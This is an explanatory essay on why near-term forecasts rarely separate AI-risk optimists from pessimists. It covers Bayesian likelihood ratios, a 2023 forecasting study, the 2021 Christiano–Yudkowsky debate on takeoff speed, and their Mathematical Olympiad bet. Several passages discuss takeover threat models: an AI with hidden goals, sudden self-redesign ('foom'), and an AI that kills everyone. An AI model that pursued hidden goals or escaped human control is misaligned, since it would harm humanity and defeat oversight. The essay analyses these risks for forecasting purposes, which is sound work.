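# Near-Term Predictions That Divide AI Risk Optimists and Pessimists, and Why They Are Scarce

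## What a near-term test of AI risk views would need to be

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how likely it is to destroy human civilisation. Some put the chance this century at one in a thousand or lower, others at one in four or higher. Both sides include people who know the subject well and can restate the other side's arguments. Since 2021 some of them have looked for events in the next few years that they would bet on differently, hoping the outcomes would show whose view was closer to the truth. They have found few such events, and even fewer whose outcome would change anyone's mind.

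*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one of these searches, an eight-week study in 2023 with 22 participants. Half of them began with a median estimate of 0.1% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the other half with a median of 25%. People who are this far apart about the century are often not far apart about the next few years. In a larger 2022 forecasting tournament that covered both, the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

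The two sides still give very different answers to some near-term questions, but neither expects to learn much about the risk of catastrophe from the outcomes. This is separate from the finding that they agree about other near-term events, and each finding needs its own evidence.

In this debate, pessimists give a high probability to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and optimists give a low one. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The terms "optimist" and "pessimist" don't imply a view about how powerful AI will become. In the 2023 study, the median participant on each side put roughly 90% on AI surpassing human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.

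### Why a near-term event would help

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in advance, and if it comes true, there will be no survivors to score it. Confirming that a collapse was unrecoverable would take a million years. If optimists are right, they won't have proof until 2100, long after governments and companies have made the decisions that depended on who was right.

A forecast about 2028, by contrast, can be checked in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is an initial assessment of the institute's 2022 tournament, covering the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by then. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores give little reason to trust one side's view of the century over the other's.

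A good general record is also weak evidence because it comes from short-range forecasts. Most of the optimists in the 2023 study were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts over short periods. But as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, most of the research on such forecasting concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one of the competitions they cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. It is unknown how much of that accuracy holds over eight decades. A more useful test would be a particular event that people expect, or don't expect, *because* of what they believe about catastrophe.

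### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

How much would such an event have to show? Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an exact answer. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and a probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. In the form found in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, a textbook page, the rule is:

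posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are a person's odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are their odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose an alarming event has a 20% chance of occurring by 2030 if the world is heading for an AI catastrophe, and a 2% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so anyone who accepts those figures and sees the event should multiply their odds of catastrophe by 10.

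Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition. An observation twice as probable on one hypothesis as on the other carries one bit of evidence. A ratio of four to one is two bits, and a ratio of eight to one is three. Bits from independent observations add up, but two newspaper reports of the same accident are not independent, so they don't count as two pieces of evidence about AI.

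For an optimist at 0.1% to reach the pessimist's 25%, their odds would have to rise from 1 to 999 to 1 to 3. That is a factor of 333, or about 8.4 bits of evidence. Eight independent one-bit observations would bring the optimist to about 20%, and a ninth would bring them to 34%. A single observation would be enough only if it were about 333 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in any other, such as an event with a one-in-three chance in the first case and a one-in-a-thousand chance in the second. Few candidates for the years before 2030 look that decisive.

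Someone who starts with a low probability can therefore see strong evidence, update correctly and still end up with a low probability. Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* gives the example of a group of blood donors in which about 1 in 100,000 carry HIV, and a positive screening result is 500 times more likely for a carrier than for anyone else. A positive result is nearly nine bits of evidence, more than the optimist above would need, yet a donor who tests positive still has only about a 0.5% chance of carrying the virus.

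A pessimist likewise needs 8.4 bits of reassuring evidence to come down to 0.1%. If two people read the evidence the same way, each new observation moves both by the same number of bits in the same direction. Their estimates then change as follows.

| Evidence for catastrophe | Optimist's estimate | Pessimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits against | 0.01% | 4% |
| None | 0.1% | 25% |
| 1 bit for | 0.2% | 40% |
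| 3 bits for | 0.8% | 73% |
| 5 bits for | 3.1% | 91% |
| 8.4 bits for | 25% | 99% |

In every row the two remain 8.4 bits apart. In percentage points, alarming news at first widens the gap between them and reassuring news narrows it, mostly because the pessimist's estimate starts higher and can fall further. Two reasonable people could watch the same events for years and see the gap between their percentages grow.

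All of this assumes that a single number can express each person's uncertainty. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disputes this. Suppose you know that one face of a die has a star and think three others might. You could reasonably answer one in six if asked how confident you are of rolling a star, and four in six if asked how plausible it is. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly like this, coming more from ignorance than from chance, and recommends measuring the two answers separately. If someone's estimate is a range, there is no exact number of bits of evidence that would move them to another view, but comparing likelihoods still shows which direction they should move.

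### Two conditions

A near-term event can test the two views only if it meets two conditions. Optimists and pessimists must give it clearly different probabilities. It must also be a crux, meaning its outcome would change someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

It is easy to invent a question that divides optimists and pessimists without testing their views on AI risk. Suppose a pessimist gives a 60% chance that a film made entirely by AI will win a major festival prize by 2030, and an optimist gives 10%. If such a film wins, the pessimist will have given the result six times the probability that the optimist did. For an onlooker who initially trusted both equally, that is about 2.6 bits of evidence in the pessimist's favour. The question would make a good bet, but the two may have disagreed only about the taste of festival juries, in which case the result gives neither of them a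 reason to change their mind about extinction.

A crux without diverging forecasts is just as easy to construct. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist both see a 10% chance that researchers will find, by 2030, a reliable way to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. The pessimist mainly fears hidden goals, so success would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 5%, and failure would raise it to 27%. The optimist has always assumed that somebody would solve such problems in time, so their estimate stays near 0.1% either way. Because both made the same forecast, they have nothing to bet on, and neither will have predicted the result better than the other.

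The 2023 study included questions of both kinds. The pessimists' median probability that the government would require testing of AI models before their release was 80% and the optimists' was 10%, but neither group's median estimate of catastrophe depended on the answer. Both groups' median probability that researchers would solve alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that fit human ones, was 5%. A solution would have lowered the pessimists' median estimate of catastrophe to 2% and left the optimists' unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues then measured how much each answer would change a person's estimate (its value of information) and how much it would narrow the gap between two people's estimates (its value of discrimination).

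The two conditions are also in tension, for arithmetic reasons. Suppose both people agree that an event has a 40% chance if catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not, so the event provides one bit of evidence about catastrophe. The pessimist gives catastrophe a one-in-four chance, so they must forecast 25% for the event, while the optimist must forecast 20%. Most people would call that agreement, and hardly anyone would bet on it. Even for the ten-to-one event described earlier, the pessimist forecasts 6.5% and the optimist 2%. A gap as wide as the one over the film prize can't come from their disagreement about catastrophe alone. If the optimist forecasts 10% and the two agree about how the event depends on catastrophe, the pessimist can go no higher than about 32%. A wider gap means that they also disagree about something else, which may or may not concern AI risk.

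Scientists in other fields have run into a similar tension. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues recommend adversarial collaboration for stubborn disputes. Researchers who disagree design the deciding tests together and agree beforehand on what result would count for whom, often with a neutral umpire. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from one such collaboration among supporters of rival theories of consciousness, warns that because every theory must make a prediction about the test, the search for one can end at something peripheral to all of them. A theory that the experiment does not directly address may also need extra assumptions to yield a prediction, and its supporters then have little confidence in that prediction.

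A joint test also doesn't guarantee that anyone will change their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and roughly 41% gave an answer that the researchers classed as complicated. Those scholars were mostly arguing over experiments they could run, while people arguing about AI risk in 2100 have fewer ways to test their claims.

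### More than two views

So far the optimist and the pessimist have been two imaginary people with one number each. Views vary more within each real group, and that variation affects what any single event can test.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes four reasons an optimist might expect humanity to survive. Science may never produce extremely powerful AI, or humanity may ban it. If it does arrive, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Very fast progress over the next three years would count heavily against an optimist who relies on a scientific plateau, but not against one who relies on the goals of AI systems, because that optimist could have predicted the same progress. Whether someone counts as an optimist also depends on the definition of disaster. The paper's definition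 includes a loss of human autonomy and covers the next few thousand years, so a person could be an optimist by the 2023 study's definition and a pessimist by this one.

Pessimists also differ about how a catastrophe would happen. Many worry about a sudden, decisive act by an AI far more capable than humans. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) also describes an "accumulative" path, on which smaller social and ethical harms build up until they cross a critical threshold. A decade without a dramatic AI attack would reassure pessimists who worry about a sudden act more than those who worry about gradual harm.

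Some evidence supports a rough division into two camps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that opinions clustered around seeing AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. But 78% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the two clusters do not correspond to worried and unworried experts. Many of the optimists in the 2023 study also said they were concerned about the risks of advanced AI, including extinction. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues more broadly against sorting people into camps. It lists many separate questions people disagree on, from whether intelligence can be quantified to whether a few companies hold too much power, and notes that plenty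 of people combine the answers in ways that fit neither stereotype.

Some critics assign no probability to AI doom. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of premises, records two who hold that talk of doom is speculation about unknown mechanisms and that putting a probability on it is invalid. Someone with that view would pass for an optimist in most conversations, but they have no prior odds for a likelihood ratio to multiply, so a near-term event cannot test their position in the way it could test an estimate of 0.1%.

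## The 2021 search for bets between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Between September and November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent many hours in online chats looking for something to bet on. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among the first to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. Christiano works on AI alignment and had led a team on it at OpenAI. They disagreed about how AI would develop in the years before it became overwhelmingly powerful, and each thought recent history supported his view. They agreed on one bet, about the Mathematical Olympiad.

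Christiano was not an optimist. On 21 September, he told Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that it was easy to see how AI with the wrong goals could ruin the future. He also said this danger had almost nothing to do with the speed of takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. But the two men mostly argued about takeoff, so they could easily find a bet that divided them without finding a crux. Yudkowsky had already imagined an AI that doubled the world economy over four years, much as Christiano expected, and concluded that everyone would still die.

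### Two views of takeoff

Christiano had set out his view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which he and Yudkowsky debated on 14 September. The essay's central forecast is that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates of 3% to 4% a year, output doubles in about two decades. To double in four years, it must grow about 19% a year, so on this view the world will have plenty of warning that something extraordinary is happening.

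The forecast rests on the argument that progress is steady in crowded fields. Before anyone can build an AI that transforms the world in months, somebody can build a slightly worse one that would still be worth a fortune. Investors will anticipate this and invest heavily. Once many well-funded teams are working on a problem, they find the easy improvements quickly, so large jumps mostly happen where few people have been trying. Christiano's example of such a jump was AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go programs had mostly been the work of individual programmers before DeepMind, a large laboratory, took up the problem.

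In the comments on a later discussion (Christiano and Yudkowsky, November 2021), Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and 10% to 20% to the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky had in mind. Even someone who had been certain of the first outcome would therefore gain less than two bits of evidence over Christiano if it happened.

Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. One of his reasons was that small differences in design can produce enormous differences in effect. The chain reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grows without limit if each is 1.001 times the size. Chimpanzees, he argued, have at least 95% of the brain machinery of humans and far less than 10% of the impact. An AI that lacks one ingredient of general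 intelligence might do little, and the next one might redesign itself and far surpass humans, a process both men called "foom".

His other reason was that legal barriers keep the economy from using most of what a clever machine could offer. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. Builders can't put up houses where the law forbids them, even if AI might lower the cost of construction. He therefore expected AI to have little effect on world output until an AI was capable enough to bypass the economy altogether.

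The two positions were closer than they sounded. Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky allowed the step from subhuman to superhuman AI to take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years, and Christiano expected about two years. Christiano ruled out two hours. He said an AI that could go from human level to superintelligence in two hours would come years after one that needed two years, so the slower AI would reach superintelligence first. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would come years earlier.

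### Christiano's offer and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano wanted to bet because Yudkowsky kept claiming that people who reasoned about smooth progress had been surprised by AlphaGo, by OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and by AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano answered that, if so, Yudkowsky should be able to say in advance what would surprise them next. He offered to bet on almost anything in AI and let Yudkowsky choose the subject. He suggested, among other things, the economic value of language and coding models after two, five and ten years, scores on standard tests, robotics, wages in various industries and the price of computing power.

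Yudkowsky replied that his confident claims were about a later period, after AI "starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere" and the turbulence subsides. He claimed to know little about the years before that. If asked whether some trend would continue for three more years, he said, he would extrapolate it, as would superforecasters and Christiano. Cotra objected that someone who disagreed so sharply with superforecasters about the eventual outcome should also disagree with them about something earlier. Yudkowsky mentioned that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he had accepted their figure at the time.

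World economic growth looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Christiano thought that a year of 10% growth before any catastrophe was very likely, while Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine without some political upheaval. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a year of pandemic, but he agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the world Christiano expected. Christiano would win if the growth came, but if it never came, only the end of the world could prove Yudkowsky right, and by then he couldn't collect. They agreed that they needed a way to give Yudkowsky credit earlier, but didn't find one.

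### Coding assistants

OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes computer code, a few weeks before the first conversation. Yudkowsky thought it was surprisingly capable at release. Christiano called it an impressive demonstration that was still almost useless, and said he would bet on that. He expected coding assistants to improve gradually and to speed up programming a great deal before AI became dangerous. His rough guess was that Codex's value would quickly reach some starting level below $10 million a year and then double annually.

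Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it, so he might bet against any specific path Christiano named. Christiano didn't want that bet because he was confident only that Codex's value wouldn't jump, and was no more confident than Yudkowsky that it would succeed commercially.

So Yudkowsky suggested ignoring stagnation. Christiano would win if income from Codex grew along a smooth exponential curve, and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier. Christiano said this measure was unfair to Yudkowsky, because programmers take time to adopt a new tool, so income could rise smoothly even if the tool's ability jumped. Yudkowsky added that competition could hold down the sellers' income no matter how much the tool was worth to its users. Neither proposed a number that would separate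 smooth growth from jumpy growth, and the idea lapsed.

Readers ran into the same problem with GPT-3 in the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, plotted how well successive models predicted a standard collection of text and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the curve didn't measure what had surprised people, which was GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and that nobody had predicted this ability from the curve. Yudkowsky agreed with Branwen and said that even the end of the world might have smooth trend lines underneath it. Christiano was happy to forecast revenue, jobs or test scores instead, and asked for another measure if none of those would do. A bet on the curve would have left out what Yudkowsky cared about, which nobody had a way to measure.

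### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a new program from an academic group. It had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, while DeepMind had trained its own program, MuZero, on at least 200 million. Yudkowsky said that if the reports were right, they flatly falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI, because this was a frontier where a leading laboratory had made a serious effort.

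Branwen estimated that the older method would have needed about four times as many frames to match the new one. Yudkowsky had first supposed a gain of ten to a hundred times. Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought gains of about four times and two times on the same test, so he did not find another factor of four remarkable. He also doubted that DeepMind had tried hard on the problem, since learning Atari games from very little play had almost no commercial value, and he thought a few researchers could make a large difference there. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had worked seriously on the problem and failed.

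DeepMind published similar results almost immediately, and a contact there said the company had tried the key technique earlier, before it focused on learning from little data, and then ignored it for a while. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, asked whether a fourfold gain had ever been enough to challenge Christiano. Yudkowsky said no, because software ordinarily improved fourfold in two years. Later in November he conceded that Christiano had won a "Bayes point".

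Christiano and Yudkowsky had not bet on EfficientZero, because it was already public when they began to discuss it. But it is the clearest case in the transcripts of one of them gaining credit over the other. Both called the update small and said it should be considered together with other such cases. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to gain a little credit in most weeks and lose a larger amount all at once every year or two.

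Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano gives a trend a 90% chance of continuing and Yudkowsky gives it 70%. If it continues, an onlooker gains about 0.4 bits of evidence for Christiano. If it breaks, the onlooker gains about 1.6 bits for Yudkowsky. One break outweighs four continuations, so a single result like EfficientZero can't settle much. A fair score requires choosing a list of trends in advance, which the two never did.

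### Translation and self-driving cars

The next day Yudkowsky asked for a concrete picture of 2024, including whether he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through a machine. Christiano's median forecast was that machines would translate in real time about as well as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He expected speech translation to work too, with longer delays and higher costs, but he didn't expect ordinary video-call software to include it yet. He thought Google would probably lead and the whole industry might bring in tens of millions of dollars a year.

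Yudkowsky also expected good translation to be possible and not very profitable, so they had nothing to bet on. They came closer to disagreeing about who would produce it. Christiano expected a large company to do it by scaling up and refining known methods. Yudkowsky thought that few people were exploring new ideas in translation, and he gave a newcomer a better chance of producing the breakthrough. When Christiano asked why that view didn't imply different odds of somebody overtaking Google, Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure that this was where they disagreed, and he didn't give odds.

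Only Christiano gave figures on self-driving cars. He put the chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024 at one in three. He gave Waymo, Google's sister company, a two-thirds chance of also operating in many cities if Tesla succeeded, and a 10% chance of reaching about half of the big American cities if Tesla didn't. In September Yudkowsky had said that the company that ended the world would be able to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved it. Christiano thought such cars would probably be common by then. This disagreement was about how soon the world would end, and Yudkowsky gave no probability for 2024 that Christiano could bet against.

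### Signs of the other's world

After failing to agree on bets, Christiano and colleagues asked what would make Christiano and Yudkowsky each suspect that the other was right. Yudkowsky said that spending of more than $50 billion on a single project to build general AI would be weak evidence for Christiano's view. He guessed that spending of $10 trillion would favour Christiano's view by perhaps twenty to one, or a little over four bits. In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano, he also named very large increases in world output as evidence for Christiano's view.

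Christiano answered that he expected the whole effort to cost about $10 trillion, including chip manufacture, data centres and research across many firms. He had seen Yudkowsky's figure before giving his own, so the match is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. He thought $100 billion was only slightly high for one company to spend on training a single model.

Christiano's own list of warning signs was harder to check. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI in general grew slowly, or if systems looked very clever but added little value. He would also do so if a new design improved performance on an economically important task as much as a tenfold increase in model size would, or if a giant effort at Google to automate the company had no large effect on the outside economy.

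Most of the remaining candidates were events that would come too late to help. Yudkowsky said that a Tesla project to build a factory that could copy itself, including its chips and solar panels, would clearly show that they were in the world Christiano expected. Christiano expected highly automated factories, but only after the four-year doubling had begun. A rigorous Turing test, in which a skilled judge tries to tell an AI from a person, did not distinguish their views either, because neither expected an AI to pass one before the final phase.

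### Who was unwilling to bet

Each man thought it was the other's turn to make an offer. Christiano had named about ten quantities, invited Yudkowsky to add any other, and given off-the-cuff forecasts when asked. He said that if their methods really agreed about everything before the end, Yudkowsky could not claim the better record. Critics of Yudkowsky later concluded that his theory made either no unusual near-term predictions or only general ones, such as that surprises will happen, which are hard to bet on.

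Yudkowsky saw himself as having the vaguer expectations. In the comments on "Yudkowsky and Christiano", he asked Christiano to write down his view of the next five years, which would earn credit if it came true even if nobody had bet against it. He had also said that he might buy insurance against a whole group of trends breaking upwards, if Christiano would sell it cheaply enough. He couldn't have predicted that Go would be the trend to break in 2016, but he thought that some trend would. His defenders later said that he had repeatedly proposed such bets and that Christiano hadn't accepted them.

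The transcripts give each side some support. Christiano supplied nearly all the numbers. When Cotra suggested betting on a set of mathematics problems, or on six such tests together, Yudkowsky first wanted to know that he and Christiano wouldn't be using the same trend line. But a median forecast is little use to an opponent who objects only to overconfidence. To bet against Christiano's confidence, Yudkowsky needed to know how much probability Christiano gave to outcomes far from the median, for many trends at once, and Christiano seldom said. Christiano did say he would bet if Yudkowsky could find any way to count upward breaks.

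Both men had real doubts about whether finding bets was worthwhile. Yudkowsky decided that learning enough about particular industries to beat superforecasters wasn't a good use of his effort, and Christiano called that fair. Christiano later wondered whether the bets were worth anyone's time, and said that if they weren't, he had been wrong to claim the high ground.

### The 2021 statements in December 2026

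Five years on, spending on AI has moved towards Christiano's forecast. In 2021 he put research spending on AI at about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Stargate is a network of data centres, not one training run, but a project of that size is past the point at which Yudkowsky said an onlooker should begin to lean towards Christiano. No project is close to $10 trillion, which would be much stronger evidence for Christiano's view.

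In one of his more specific forecasts about the same boom, Christiano wrongly predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose its large profit margins and fall behind other companies exposed to AI. It became the most valuable company in the world. Yudkowsky had made no counterprediction, so this counts against Christiano as a forecaster of chip markets but is little evidence about takeoff.

Coding tools have earned far more than Christiano's rough guess allowed. Revenue that started below $10 million a year in 2021 and doubled annually would still be below $320 million in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in December 2025 that its coding tool alone had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release. Yudkowsky would have won if he had bet on "anything else" against that curve. It is less clear whether the industry's revenue jumped, which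 was the question that mattered to both of them, because rival tools were already selling well when Anthropic's arrived.

AI ability has grown more steadily. The evaluator METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Christiano predicted this kind of fast but regular climb through the range of human ability. The climb also fits the one general forecast that Yudkowsky volunteered in September 2021, that AI would take less and less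 time to go from first managing a task to surpassing the best humans at it. Christiano had likewise expected this progression to take years, compared with the decades it took in chess and Go.

The economic effect of all this code is smaller than its volume suggests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Yudkowsky's argument about bottlenecks predicts a gap like this. Christiano also expected bottlenecks but thought they would matter less.

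Progress in translation has fit both views, as expected given that the two made no bet on it. By 2024 general-purpose chatbots translated well between major languages, and OpenAI had demonstrated live spoken interpretation. Google began adding speech translation to its video calls in 2025, so Christiano was about right that ordinary software wouldn't have this feature in 2024. His self-driving forecasts also held up. At the end of 2024 Tesla's system still needed a supervising driver and Waymo served only a few cities, which was the combination he had thought most likely.

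American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of investment in AI, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). That is fast for a rich country, but Christiano's doubling would require the whole world to grow more than four times as fast for four years. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its trend. Christiano set no date for the doubling, so ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't count against him yet, though it would if AI far beyond human ability arrived before growth sped up.

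The most direct test concerns AI research itself. Christiano expected AI to take over this work gradually. At some point humans and AI together would become twice as productive as before, then double again in less time. AI doing all the research sounded to Yudkowsky like something that would happen only after the world had ended. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

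If Kavukcuoglu is right, AI is already speeding up research while people still do much of the work, as Christiano expected. Christiano could see the October report as describing an early stage of the same process, while Yudkowsky could say that systems missing some essential ingredient do a great deal of work without changing the pace. Neither Kavukcuoglu's account nor the report gives a figure for how much AI has sped up research, so they don't show how far DeepMind is from the doubling that Christiano described.

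## The Mathematical Olympiad bet and what it settled

The one bet that Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on in 2021 concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who get four and a half hours on each of two successive days to solve three problems. Each answer is a proof marked out of seven, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. Epoch AI found that gold required five complete solutions in seven of the ten years before 2025 and four in the other three. The last problem of each day, number 3 or 6, is usually the hardest, and even professional mathematicians sometimes struggle with it.

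### The terms

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) recorded the terms in February 2022. Yudkowsky would win if, for any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before it could win a gold medal within the contestants' time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" and didn't raise the figure when Christiano invited him to, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%. They bet credibility, which Christiano measured in bits.

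Christiano's snap judgement had been far more confident that AI would not win gold by 2025. He raised his estimate to 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He later pointed out that he had seen no new AI results in between, so the change came from what he had learned about the exam.

His main worry was that a conventional theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs, would get lucky. Problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical, and many geometry problems and inequalities that require insight from a student can also be solved with enough brute calculation. In a year with several such problems, a program with little general ability might win gold. He thought a silver or bronze was much more likely, at perhaps 20%, and said that result would not count in Yudkowsky's favor.

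Christiano therefore added a second prediction that was closer to what he believed about machines. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests. He would have preferred to choose that problem after seeing the exam, but he committed to a rule instead. The hardest problem would be number 6 by default, but number 3 if either number 6 was geometry, or number 3 was combinatorics (problems about counting and arrangement) and number 6 was algebra.

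One reader, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, thought 4% and 8% were too close together. The reader argued that the five easiest problems in 2015 were mostly of kinds that suit a machine, so a specialised program might have scored 35 points without being able to start on the combinatorics problem at the end. Christiano agreed that the hardest problem was the tougher test, but thought the gap was smaller than the reader did.

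### Silver, gold and full marks

The first serious attempt came in July 2024, when two Google DeepMind programs reached silver-medal level (Scientific American, *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad*, 2024). AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, solved three problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points, one short of gold, but took two to three days. Christiano said the result fit well with how he had expected an AI to come close, by solving easy problems, geometry and an equation that rewarded brute force.

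Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the bet in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept formal or written proofs, with no partial credit. The system had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, and nobody could adjust it after seeing them. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best, but it could mark its own answers if the marking looked defensible. Christiano also conceded that public AI progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

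In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. IMO officials confirmed Google's score, according to AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025), and former medallists marked OpenAI's answers. Both systems were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose, not the formal theorem provers that Christiano had worried about. A three-person team at OpenAI had decided only a few months earlier to use Olympiad problems to train a model to think for hours at a time, according to Scientific American (2025).

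Yudkowsky won the bet. Manifold resolved *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* as a yes in December 2025, after Christiano confirmed the result. The two had never fully agreed on the deadline. Yudkowsky's version required the technical capability to exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's required the AI to be built before the contest. The July systems met both conditions.

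A year later, in July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, each announced that their AI systems had scored the full 42 points, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. Xiaohongshu said that its system had worked within a time limit and without human help, and that it had submitted the answers to the organisers for marking. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the system was the lightest of the three models in its family. Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the same problems to four other leading models, and all four scored 42.

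### The hardest problem

Christiano's second prediction came out in his favour. In 2024 problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so by his rule the hardest problem was number 3. AlphaProof solved number 6 and failed on number 3. If Christiano had named the last problem, number 6, as the hardest, he would have had to argue that AlphaProof's solution didn't count because it took too long.

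In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics. Neither exception applied, so problem 6 counted as the hardest. It was the only problem that both gold-level systems failed to solve. No AI had come close in 2022 or 2023.

Christiano gained nothing from this, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained 0.06 bits. The perfect scores of 2026 include the hardest problem by any definition, but they came one contest too late to count. Christiano had thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, and the 2026 scores suggest he was right for the period of the bet but not for much longer.

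### What one bet was worth

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it 8%. A win would therefore be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view, while a failure would be only about 0.13 bits of evidence for Christiano's, because both had thought failure likely, at 84% and 92%. An onlooker who had trusted the two equally would have moved to 67% in Yudkowsky's favour after a win, but only to 52% in Christiano's favour after a failure.

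These figures also show how much the bet could be expected to reveal before anyone knew the result. If Christiano's 8% was right, he would gain 0.13 bits 92% of the time and lose one bit 8% of the time:

0.92 × 0.131 − 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.04 bits

If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, his expected gain was:

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05 bits

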